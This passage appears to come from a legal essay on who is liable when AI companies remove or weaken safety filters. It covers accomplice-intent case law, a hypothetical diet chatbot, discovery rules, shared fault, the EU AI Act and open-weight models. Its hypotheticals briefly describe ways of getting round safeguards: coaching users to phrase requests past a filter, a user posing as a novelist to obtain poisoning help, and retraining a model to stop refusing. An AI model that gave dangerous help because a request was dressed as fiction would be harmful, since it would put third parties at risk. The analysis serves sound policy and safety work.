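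Just Security draws three factors from the contrast. The last column of the table applies them to hypothetical AI companies.

| Factor | Backpage | FedEx | Possible sign of intent at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| How detailed the help was | Staff edited individual ads | Drivers delivered parcels as they did for anyone | Support staff teach a customer to word requests so that the filter misses them |
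| Whom the help served | Mainly people advertising illegal services | Mainly lawful customers | The company turns the filter off only for accounts it has flagged for fraud |
| How far the business was shaped around the wrong | The company designed features for prostitution ads and expanded to win more of them | Online pharmacies were a small part of its trade | The sales plan relies on customers whom rivals have banned |

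These factors are a commentator's reading of two cases, one of which ended without a ruling, so they are a guide to evidence and not a legal test. But they fit the Justice Department's stated policy. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of its criminal division, said that developers of "neutral tools" who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse. He was speaking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency but described the law as technology neutral.

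Civil courts have also been reluctant to treat knowledge of wrongdoing as participation in it. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose after a member of the terrorist group ISIS murdered Nawras Alassaf in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub. His family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that covers anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to terrorism. According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that aiding requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that it was not enough for the family to allege that ISIS used the platforms and that the companies did little to prevent it. The platforms' algorithms recommended ISIS material to users, but the justices saw no sign that the companies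 treated it differently from other content.

Two years later, Mexico failed in a similar claim against American gun makers over their guns, which traffickers were smuggling to drug cartels. The Supreme Court of the United States (2025) explained that helping a wrong usually requires an act, and that a failure to act is rarely enough unless the defendant had a separate duty to do something. The court contrasted the gun makers with a mail-order pharmacy that, in the 1943 case *Direct Sales*, had pressed a small-town doctor to buy far more morphine than his patients could need.

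Switching off a filter is an act, so the distinction between acts and omissions seems to favour plaintiffs. The company can reply that it had no duty to run the filter and only stopped doing so, which would put it in much the same position as Twitter. This reply is more convincing if the company switched the filter off for everyone. If it did so for one customer whose requests already looked criminal, it would be more like the pharmacy.

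The Supreme Court's most recent decision on this subject is *Cox v. Sony*, from 25 March 2026. Music companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices of piracy by its subscribers. They argued that Cox disconnected customers who did not pay their bills but kept repeat offenders connected to preserve its subscription revenue (Harness IP, *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs*, 2026). A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

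All nine justices ruled for Cox. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the court held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended the infringement. A plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Selling a service to the public while knowing that some people will use it unlawfully is not enough. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but thought this rule needlessly narrow.

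Cox's conduct also helped its defense. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court rules internet providers are not liable for illegal piracy* quotes Justice Clarence Thomas as saying that Cox "repeatedly discouraged copyright infringement" by warning, suspending and disconnecting customers. The music companies had evidence of knowledge and a financial motive, but nothing like StreamCast's appeals to Napster users. In the case against Grokster, evidence of knowledge and motive was only supplementary.

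*Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) defends the ruling's result but argues that the majority "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'". It also predicts that websites hosting other people's content will claim they lacked intent even after someone told them about a specific unlawful file. An AI company could try the same argument about a user who keeps generating copies of a film character. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to sue technology companies over what users do with their tools.

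The decision interprets copyright law, however, so it does not decide claims for negligence, defective products or unfair business practices. It also concerns a company that carried other people's files. A generative model produces the text or image itself, so a court might treat the AI company as the wrongdoer instead of the wrongdoer's helper. The people suing xAI over Grok's images can make that argument. Someone who lost money to a fraudster's AI-written letters would find it harder to make, because the crime lies in how the fraudster used the letters.

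### A worked example with four records

Suppose a hypothetical company runs a chatbot that coaches people on their diets. A filter blocks advice that could encourage an eating disorder. The company removes the filter in May, and in July a user becomes seriously ill after following the chatbot's advice to fast. Her lawyers obtain four records:

- a note from the product manager ordering the removal of the filter in the next release
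- a report of a test that put 500 questions to the chatbot, in which harmful replies rose from 3 percent with the filter to 40 percent without it
- an email from a staff dietitian objecting to the release
- a plan to increase subscriptions by 25 percent by the end of June.

The lawyers argue that the company wanted to attract people looking for extreme diets. The company replies that the filter blocked harmless questions, such as how many calories an egg contains, and that it only wanted fewer needless refusals.

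| Record | What it proves | Innocent explanation | Further record that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note removing the filter | The company removed it deliberately | The filter was blocking ordinary questions | The complaints behind the note, and any narrower fix that staff proposed |
| Test result | Removal made harmful replies far more common; the manager knew this if he had read the report | Testers wrote questions to provoke bad advice, and real users seldom ask them | Access logs for the report, and a matching test on harmless questions |
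| Dietitian's objection | A qualified employee saw the danger before launch | The manager considered it and judged the refusals to be the greater problem | The manager's reply |
| Revenue target | The company had a reason to want more users | The chatbot would please ordinary dieters by answering more questions | The forecast's assumptions about who would subscribe |

The test result looks the most damaging, but the 40 percent rate of harmful replies applies to questions like those in the test, not to all users. If users ask 200,000 questions a day and 1 percent resemble the test questions, harmful replies would rise from 60 a day to 800. If the filter had also needlessly blocked 10 percent of the other 198,000 questions, and removing it cut this to 1 percent, the chatbot would answer about 17,800 more harmless questions a day.

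If the manager knew these figures, the lawyers would have a good case for recklessness, because he accepted 740 extra harmful replies a day so that more people could get answers about eggs. But the figures are consistent with either purpose.

A record helps to prove a purpose only if it would be more likely to exist with that purpose than without it. Statisticians call the comparison a likelihood ratio:

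*New odds = old odds × (chance of the record if the company wanted extreme dieters ÷ chance of the record if it only wanted fewer refusals)*

The manager would have written the note in either case, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds stay the same. The company would probably have had a revenue target either way, the test would have produced the same numbers, and the dietitian would have objected just as strongly. The four records look terrible together, and two of them are strong evidence of knowledge, but they barely help distinguish one purpose from the other.

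A fifth record could help distinguish the two purposes. Suppose an engineer had offered the manager a narrower filter, ready in a week, that would have cut needless refusals to 2 percent while keeping harmful replies in the test at 4 percent, and he turned it down. A manager who only wanted fewer refusals would usually have accepted. If such a manager would turn the offer down one time in ten, and a manager who wanted extreme dieters would turn it down nine times in ten, the likelihood ratio is 9. A court that had put the chance of the bad purpose at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, would raise it to about 69 percent, or odds of 9 to 4.

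That would satisfy the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, but it falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The numbers are invented, and judges do not calculate this way. Still, the calculation suggests that lawyers should look first for the alternatives a company rejected. If the manager had turned down the narrower filter because it would "lose us the fasting crowd", his intent would be clear without any arithmetic. If he had adopted it as soon as it was ready, the company's explanation would be much easier to believe.

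### Getting the records

Nearly all of these documents belong to the company. In an American civil case, plaintiffs obtain them mainly through discovery, in which each side can demand material that is relevant to the dispute and proportionate to its importance. But a plaintiff ordinarily has to survive a motion to dismiss before full discovery begins. The Alassaf family and Mexico both lost at that stage, whereas the studios suing Grokster obtained internal emails and draft advertisements. Public prompts, marketing and former employees are therefore valuable, because a plaintiff may need some sign of a company's purpose before getting access to its internal records.

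A company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. In August 2026 a group of State attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI to keep all potentially relevant documents and data about the Hugging Face intrusion. Under the federal rules, a judge can order measures to repair the damage if a party carelessly loses electronic records and the loss harms its opponent. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the judge may tell jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to that party.

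An AI case needs technical records as well as emails. An expert who wants to repeat a conversation with and without the filter needs the old model, its system prompt and its filter settings, and a company that updates its product every few weeks may not keep them. Keeping users' conversations also raises privacy concerns. In 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to retain ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in copyright suits, and the company objected that this invaded its users' privacy.

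Privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers that seek or give legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so the diet company could not hide its test result by emailing the report to a lawyer. It also doesn't protect a document that the company would have produced anyway for business reasons. In 2020, for example, a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a hacker's theft of customer data, although a law firm had arranged the work. A company also loses privilege if it used the lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud.

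State attorneys general can subpoena records before they sue. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported on a subpoena that California Attorney General Bonta issued before his lawsuit. The dispute over OpenAI's response is now part of that lawsuit. Bonta alleges that OpenAI supplied public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to share information.

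Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can share a lot and still withhold what an investigator most wants. OpenAI may also have good reasons for some redactions, such as protecting a third party that has not yet fixed a security flaw. Its refusal to hand over documents is therefore weak evidence of what they contain. As a litigant, Bonta can now seek the same material through discovery, and a judge can inspect disputed documents privately before deciding what OpenAI must disclose.

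The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena under the state's consumer-protection law that, according to Gizmodo, demands the names of anyone who raised concerns. Fifteen states, including Iowa, had earlier asked OpenAI to ensure that no employee suffers for protected whistleblowing. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out the tension between the two requests. Investigators need these people because someone who objected before a launch can testify about who heard the objection and how they answered. But staff who expect a prosecutor to get their names may keep quiet.

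Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs also cannot use a company's later safety measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct or a defect if the measure would have made the earlier injury less likely. Without such a rule, companies might delay repairs for fear of appearing to admit fault. Plaintiffs can still use the measure for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was possible when the company denies it. The woman whose photograph Grok altered on 2 January could not use X's mid-January block to prove that xAI had been careless, but she could use it to rebut a claim by xAI that no such block could have been built.

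Rule 407 does not cover safeguards that existed before the injury, so the diet company's old filter would be admissible. Many federal courts also distinguish a repair from the investigation that led to it. California's rule is narrower, because the state's highest court decided in 1974 that it does not apply to strict liability claims.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier for injured people to prove their claims. It expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

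The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

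The Directive would help the diet company's user a great deal, because she could win compensation without proving fault or finding out why the manager removed the filter. It would not help a prosecutor who has to prove purpose. It also would not help Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it.

### Whether this punishes candid debate

A company whose staff argue openly about risk will leave more incriminating documents than one whose staff stay silent. If prosecutors quote every objection as proof of guilt, managers will tell employees to stop putting objections in writing, and dangerous products may reach the public with less scrutiny.

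There is good evidence for this worry. In an experiment the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors considered a car company that had decided against a safety improvement. They tended to award higher punitive damages if the company had first compared the cost of the improvement with the lives it would save. Companies also adapt to litigation. Google let many internal chats delete themselves after 24 hours, including some relevant to a lawsuit by the game maker Epic. In 2023 the judge told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case.

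That instruction helps by giving a company that already expects a lawsuit less reason to stay silent, but it does not deter a company from discouraging written objections years before anyone sues. For such companies, the better protection is for courts to be precise about what an objection proves. The dietitian's email shows that the manager had a warning if he read it, but a judge can tell jurors that it is not evidence that he wanted users to fall ill.

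Candid records can also be a company's best defence. The diet company says it removed the filter to reduce needless refusals. It will struggle to persuade a jury of this without the complaints, the measurements and the manager's reply to the dietitian. The trial judge in the Captain Cook College case allowed for honest misjudgments, but a company needs records of its internal debate to show that its misjudgment was honest.

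Alabama's investigators could also request the objections and the managers' replies with employees' names removed, and seek a name only if that person's testimony turned out to matter.

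## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and user

Even when good records show why a company removed a safeguard, that company is seldom the only party a victim can blame. Another firm may have built the model, and someone else may have used it to hurt people.

Suppose the story company has switched off its output filter, and a subscriber pretends to be writing a crime novel. The app helps him plan how to poison his business partner, who survives with damaged kidneys. She sues the subscriber, the story company and the AI firm that trained the model. A California jury values her losses at $1 million, with $600,000 for medical costs and lost earnings and $400,000 for pain and suffering.

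### Shared fault in percentages

The subscriber meant to hurt her, so his liability is clear. She accuses the two companies of negligence. The story company switched off a filter designed to stop such replies. The case against the AI firm is weaker, because it trained the model to refuse and supplied the filter. But it let any customer turn the filter off by ticking a box, and its own tests had shown that the model often answered dangerous questions if they were framed as fiction.

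A jury that blames all three assigns each a percentage of the responsibility. There is no formula for this, but the American Law Institute's guidance is to consider how each party's conduct created the risk, including what that party knew or was indifferent to, and how closely that conduct was connected to the harm. A memo warning the story company about poisoners would increase its share. The jury might assign 60 percent to the subscriber, 30 percent to the story company and 10 percent to the AI firm.

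If the subscriber has no money, what the victim collects depends on the state's rule about missing shares.

| Rule | Story company pays | AI firm pays | Victim goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each defendant owes only its own share | $300,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| California's mixed rule | $570,000 | $190,000 | $240,000 |
| Each defendant can be made to pay everything | $750,000 | $250,000 | Nothing |

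In California, each defendant can be liable for all $600,000 of the financial losses. The two companies would ordinarily split that sum in proportion to their fault, with the story company paying $450,000 and the AI firm $150,000. For pain and suffering, each owes only its own percentage of the $400,000, which adds $120,000 for the story company and $40,000 for the AI firm. If the story company is bankrupt too, the AI firm owes $640,000 despite having only 10 percent of the fault. Many companies that build on AI models are small, so developers have good reason to care whether their customers could pay damages.

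The victim's own carelessness also counts. In the earlier example, the user took the overdose herself. If a jury found her 20 percent responsible, a California court would reduce her award by 20 percent. Most states award nothing if the victim's share reaches or passes half.

The jury can assign these percentages only if it can tell who contributed what. To determine this, Hacker and Holweg propose in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the modified model be compared with the original, which developers should keep for this purpose. They would hold the modifier liable if only the modified model gives the harmful reply at a statistically significant rate, and the developer liable if the original does too. The two may be jointly liable if both contributed.

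Comparing the altered system with the original works well when a company has retrained a model, but when a company has removed a filter, it is unclear which system counts as the original. Suppose the system gives dangerous answers to 2 of 1,000 test requests with the filter and 150 without it. The AI firm will say that the original was the filtered system, and the company that removed the filter will say that it was the model alone. The AI firm has the better argument if it supplied the model and filter together, but a weaker one if it sold the filter as an optional extra.

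Hilbert would borrow from the US law on cleaning up toxic waste, under which each contributor is fully liable unless it shows its share is smaller. This rule would help a victim who cannot tell who changed which setting, but it could draw a careful developer into every lawsuit about its customers' products.

### When a later choice breaks the chain

Both companies will argue that the subscriber's crime was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. A crime can qualify, but usually not if the risk of that kind of crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. The filter was there partly to stop poisoners, so the story company cannot claim that the subscriber's crime was unexpected.

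The AI firm can also point to the story company's decision to switch off the filter. New York courts have considered this argument in cases about machine guards.

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastic-moulding machine crushed a 17-year-old's hand after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. A jury assigned 40 percent of the fault to the manufacturer and 60 percent to the employer. New York's highest court overturned the verdict against the manufacturer, despite evidence that it knew what the employer was doing. The court held that a manufacturer is not liable for negligence or defective design if a customer substantially alters a safe product and the alteration causes the injury.

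Later cases narrowed this protection. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the court let a jury decide whether a forklift's design was unsafe because its overhead guard was easy to remove. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenage employee lost his hand in a meat grinder after the grocery store he worked for had removed its guard. The manufacturer knew that customers removed these guards. The court held that the manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn users even if the removal defeated a claim about the design. The jury had assigned 5 percent of the two companies' responsibility to the manufacturer and 95 percent to the store.

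The AI firm's tick-box resembles the forklift's removable guard. If the story company had broken through a locked filter, the AI firm would be closer to the manufacturer in *Robinson*. *Liriano* suggests that a developer that learns its customers keep switching off a filter should at least warn them what the filter was blocking. Courts may expect more of a developer that runs the model on its own servers, because it can watch for abuse and restore the filter, whereas the maker of a meat grinder cannot do this in a customer's shop. Courts in other states often protect manufacturers less than *Robinson* does and ask whether the alteration was foreseeable.

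Nuclear power offers a stricter precedent. *Catastrophic Liability* notes that nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and argues that AI companies should similarly remain responsible when others misuse their systems.

### Product liability and strict liability

Suppose the poisoning happens in Germany and the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies. The victim does not have to prove carelessness. The story company sells the app under its own name, so it is the manufacturer, and the AI firm is the maker of a component. According to the European Parliament's summary, a component's maker is also liable if the component caused the defect and was integrated under the manufacturer's control.

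The Directive does not let a company reduce its liability because someone else's act also contributed, so the victim could collect her full compensation from either company if both are liable. The companies could then try to recover money from the subscriber. Proving a defect would be harder. The companies would argue that the app supplied information, which is not a product according to the Directive's preamble. Courts have not yet decided how that applies to software that writes new text on request.

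Under European Union rules, a reseller that strips the filter from an AI firm's chatbot and sells the result becomes a manufacturer if the modification is "substantial" and outside the original manufacturer's control. If product safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also change the hazard, create a new one or increase the risk. Removing a filter against dangerous advice plainly increases the risk, so the dispute would be about whether the removal altered the product's performance and whether the AI firm had foreseen it.

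Under the Directive, the original manufacturer is treated as controlling any modification it authorises or consents to. A developer that agrees to lift a filter at a reseller's request may therefore remain liable for the result. It has a better defence if the reseller removes the filter without permission. The reseller can avoid liability if the defect lies in a part of the product it did not modify.

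American law has a stricter rule for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Whoever carries them out must pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should apply this rule to training and deploying advanced AI systems. If a court applied it to the AI firm, the victim would not have to show that the firm was careless in using the tick-box.

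The firm could still argue that the subscriber's crime broke the chain of causation, but that argument failed in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978). Thieves had blown up a store of explosives in Alaska to hide their theft. The state's supreme court held the storage companies liable because an explosion was exactly the danger that justified strict liability for storing explosives. A single poisoning is less clearly the danger that makes advanced AI abnormally dangerous, particularly when the help came from an app for writing thrillers.

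### Who should pay first

Weil is mainly concerned about catastrophes. A developer that could cause more damage than it could pay for has too little reason to prevent it, so Weil would also allow punitive damages in smaller cases that revealed such a risk, even if nobody acted maliciously or recklessly. He would require liability insurance as well.

Strict liability for the developer could give the story company less reason to be careful, because the developer would be paying for the story company's choice. The developer could correct this by making the price of removing a safeguard reflect the risk. It could charge more for unfiltered access, or require customers to carry insurance and reimburse the developer for any judgment against it.

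The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo concedes that carelessness is harder to prove while norms of reasonable practice are still emerging, but he expects negligence law to push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security. His prediction about strict liability fits the case law, since judges have treated few activities as abnormally dangerous.

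Another view is that whoever removed the safeguard should pay first. Hilbert argues that when a customer removes the safeguards from a model it accesses through a developer's service, liability should shift from the developer towards the deployer or user. Companies that sell AI tools like this idea. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, quotes the software company Salesforce as saying that customers decide how to use its general tools and know the risk to the people affected. Anthropic told NTIA that holding developers solely responsible for all harm could hinder progress.

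The remover usually knows its own users and could have avoided the harm by leaving the safeguard on, so it is the natural first target. But a rule that excused everyone else would reward developers for making safeguards easy to remove, and would leave victims uncompensated if the remover had no money. The law professor Anat Lior, also quoted by Axios, thinks that leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies hosting and deploying the models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Negligence with shared fault can accommodate both views, because a jury can assign most of the blame to the story company and still make the AI firm pay part of the damages for providing the tick-box.

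### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or are part of certain medical devices. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, design for human oversight and have the system assessed before sale. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. These rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

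Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* (the official online text, as amended in July 2026), a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. A modification is substantial if it was not planned for in the original assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or changes the system's intended purpose.

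Removing a safeguard can count as a substantial modification under the AI Act. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists reconfigured filters, replaced guardrails and altered safety thresholds among the changes that may affect compliance. Schnurr describes an employer that uses the vendor's settings page to lower the cut-off for shortlisting candidates. This may change the system's risks even though its code and training data stay the same, and it is unclear whether the modification is substantial. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on this question when Schnurr wrote in June 2026.

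Suppose a hospital buys a high-risk system that recommends doses, then turns off a step that requires a doctor to confirm unusual ones. If the supplier assessed the system only with that step on, the hospital probably becomes the provider and needs a new assessment. If the supplier assessed it with the step both on and off, the hospital remains a deployer. As Schnurr points out, suppliers therefore influence who bears the burden later by deciding how much the first assessment covers.

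When a modifier becomes the provider of a system, the original provider no longer counts as its provider but must still help the new one. Since the July amendment, this help expressly includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the new provider access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it clearly stated that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

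Companies have an incentive to keep their changes to a model just below the threshold for substantial modification. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) predicts that deployers might steer a model with written prompts instead of retraining it, even if the effect is the same, so that they can deny having crossed that threshold. A company could delete a safety instruction from a system prompt for the same reason.

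Article 25 also does not apply to most of the cases discussed so far, because it covers only high-risk systems. The story company would be the provider of its own app under the Act, but writing fiction is not a high-risk use. The company mainly has to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and switching off the filter does not add to its duties under Article 25.

### Modified models and the compute threshold

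The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Providers must document these models, with some exceptions for open models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also test them and reduce that risk. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes some of this uncertainty to the lack of a clear definition of a model, which leaves doubt about whether some modified models are regulated.

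Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a company or person that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training computation, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

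Removing safeguards takes far less computation than the threshold. If a developer trained a model with 10²⁵ operations and another company used 10²⁰ to retrain it to stop refusing requests, the threshold would be more than 30,000 times what that company used. Switching off a filter or deleting a system prompt requires no training.

A company that removes safeguards therefore falls below the compute criterion, but it could still count as a provider under the guidelines, because the criterion is only indicative and removing the refusals from a very capable model could significantly change its systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible. It states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute.

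The Commission lets developers count safeguards towards their duty to reduce systemic risk. Under the guidelines, however, safeguards do not exempt a model from the systemic-risk category, because the Commission regards the underlying risk as still present. A modifier might also cite this rule to argue that removing safeguards cannot raise a model's official risk, since they never lowered it. But removing them undoes work that the Act requires.

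Hacker and Holweg illustrate the gap this could leave with an organisation that retrains a systemic-risk model on hate speech. The original developer would not have made the change, and the organisation might owe none of the safety duties. They propose keeping the compute threshold but adding a "consequence scan", a structured check for new or greater risks. A modifier that created a major risk would become a provider even if it used very little computation. They would usually treat someone who alters a model's internal parameters to disable its refusals as a provider. They consider changes to filters and system prompts usually insubstantial unless the scan reveals a major risk.

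This proposal fits safeguard removal much better than a test based on compute alone, but it is less predictable, because a small company can measure its compute more easily than it can decide whether a risk is "major". The story company might still fall outside the proposal, since Hacker and Holweg generally prefer to leave dangers that arise in the finished product to liability law and the high-risk rules.

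### California's ban on blaming the AI and bans on nudification

In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. The law firm Baker Botts says the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

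In the poisoning case, neither company could defend itself by saying that the model chose the words. But the law preserves defences about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so the story company could still argue that nobody would expect a murderer to use a thriller app, or that the subscriber and the AI firm deserve more of the blame. Those arguments are the most likely to decide the case. The law matters more when no human wrongdoer stands between the company and the injury, as when an AI agent breaks into another firm's computers.

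Bans on nudification, the use of AI to undress people in photographs, avoid some of these arguments by making the activity itself unlawful. A supplier covered by such a ban cannot answer a regulator just by saying that a user typed the request. The European Union added a ban to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which also amended Article 25. The EU ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Minnesota has its own ban, which xAI has so far failed to block.

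The US Take It Down Act places responsibility on whoever publishes an image and the platform that hosts it. According to Axios, the act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid report. The company whose AI generated the image may escape liability unless it also runs the platform, as with Grok and X.

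### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or "weights", so that anyone can download, run and retrain it. Once people have copies, the developer cannot watch how they use the model, restore a safeguard they have removed or take the model back. The developer can put conditions in the licence, but someone planning a crime will ignore them.

A developer that publishes a model can hardly claim that it could not foresee someone removing the safeguards. In a negligence case, a court should therefore ask whether the decision to publish was reasonable, weighing the danger of what the model could do without safeguards against the benefits to researchers and smaller companies. Releasing a small translation model would easily pass this test. Releasing a model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon would be much harder to justify,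 however well it refused such requests at release.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider whether to regulate the original developers or those who modify their models. The original developers are few and generally well resourced, but they cannot predict every modification, and strict duties might lead them to restrict harmless ones. Modifiers are many, range from individuals to large corporations, and may know too little about the underlying model to assess their changes. Williams and colleagues expect that rules requiring original developers to reduce the risk from modification will be necessary. They would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

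Making whoever removed the safeguards pay first works poorly if that party is anonymous or abroad. If a California jury assigns half the fault to an unknown person who posted a model online with its safeguards removed, the victim will probably never collect that half of her compensation for pain and suffering. She has better prospects against a company that built a product on the model, because the company chose a version that someone had advertised as unsafe.

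The EU's Product Liability Directive similarly exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exempts a hobbyist who posts a model stripped of its safeguards, but not a company that puts the model into a commercial product. Hilbert would also shift responsibility from an open model's developer to deployers and users if the developer gave adequate warnings. This is reasonable for ordinary harms, which a deployer can test for and insure against. For catastrophic harms, a warning is a poor substitute for not publishing the model, because it will not deter the person most likely to cause the harm.

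### When the company sues or the customer objects

xAI is suing a woman who says that Grok made sexualised images of her, because she brought her claim in New York and X's terms of service send disputes to Texas. The suit concerns where she may sue, not who was to blame for the images. Suing the people who requested the images would fit the usual approach to shared fault, in which a company that compensates a victim can often recover part of the money from others who contributed to the harm.

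The suit also shows how much a company can gain from its terms of service, which can set where a user has to sue, limit how much she can claim, and require her to repay the company's losses. But the terms bind only people who accepted them, so xAI has no contract to enforce against a woman who appears in a Grok image but has never used X.

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a customer penalised a developer for keeping limits on its model, whereas the usual complaint is that a developer removed them. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence work.

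Courts have ruled differently on the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

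These rulings cover how the government may treat a supplier, not who would be liable if an unrestricted model hurt someone. But they put developers in an awkward position. In a negligence case, a developer that can monitor its model and restore its safeguards will be expected to have used that power, yet the appeals court allowed the Pentagon to treat the same kind of power as a reason to avoid the supplier.

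A developer that gives in to a government demand to remove safeguards may have some protection from lawsuits. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter sued its manufacturer over the design of the escape hatch. The US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew of and the government did not. An AI company would have to show that this defence covers software. A general demand to lift all restrictions might also be too vague to count as a reasonably precise specification.

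The AI firm has no such defence when the story company asks it to unlock a filter, because it can refuse and would probably lose only a customer. If it agrees, the request is evidence that the story company made the choice, which should increase the story company's share of the fault. But the AI firm also learns from the request what the story company plans to do, so it can no longer say that the removal took it by surprise. If the story company promised to cover any damages, the promise would help only while the story company had the money to pay, and the victim could still sue the AI firm.

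## Liability of executives and directors, and criminal offences

Companies would pay the damages in the poisoning case. The person who approved removing the filter may also be liable, since employees are responsible for their own carelessness, but victims seldom pursue an employee when the employer has more money. Companies also often insure their senior staff and pay their legal costs, but a criminal conviction is much harder to pass on to an employer or insurer.

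Prosecutors normally have to prove that an executive had a guilty mind. Even in the civil case against Captain Cook College, Blake Wills was liable only because he knew the essential facts. But under a few American statutes, courts can convict an executive who knew nothing about the violation.

### The responsible-officer doctrine

Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers, relabelled them and shipped them to customers. Some shipments were mislabelled or below strength, and prosecutors charged him under the federal food and drug law, although they had no evidence that he knew about those shipments. The jury convicted him but not his company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five to four. The majority reasoned that customers cannot check medicines, so Congress could place the risk on a person "standing in responsible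 relation to a public danger".

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. In late 1971, inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about the problem. A colleague told Park that the local manager was dealing with it. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, they still found rodents. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction and $250 fine. Prosecutors had to prove that his position gave him the authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so.

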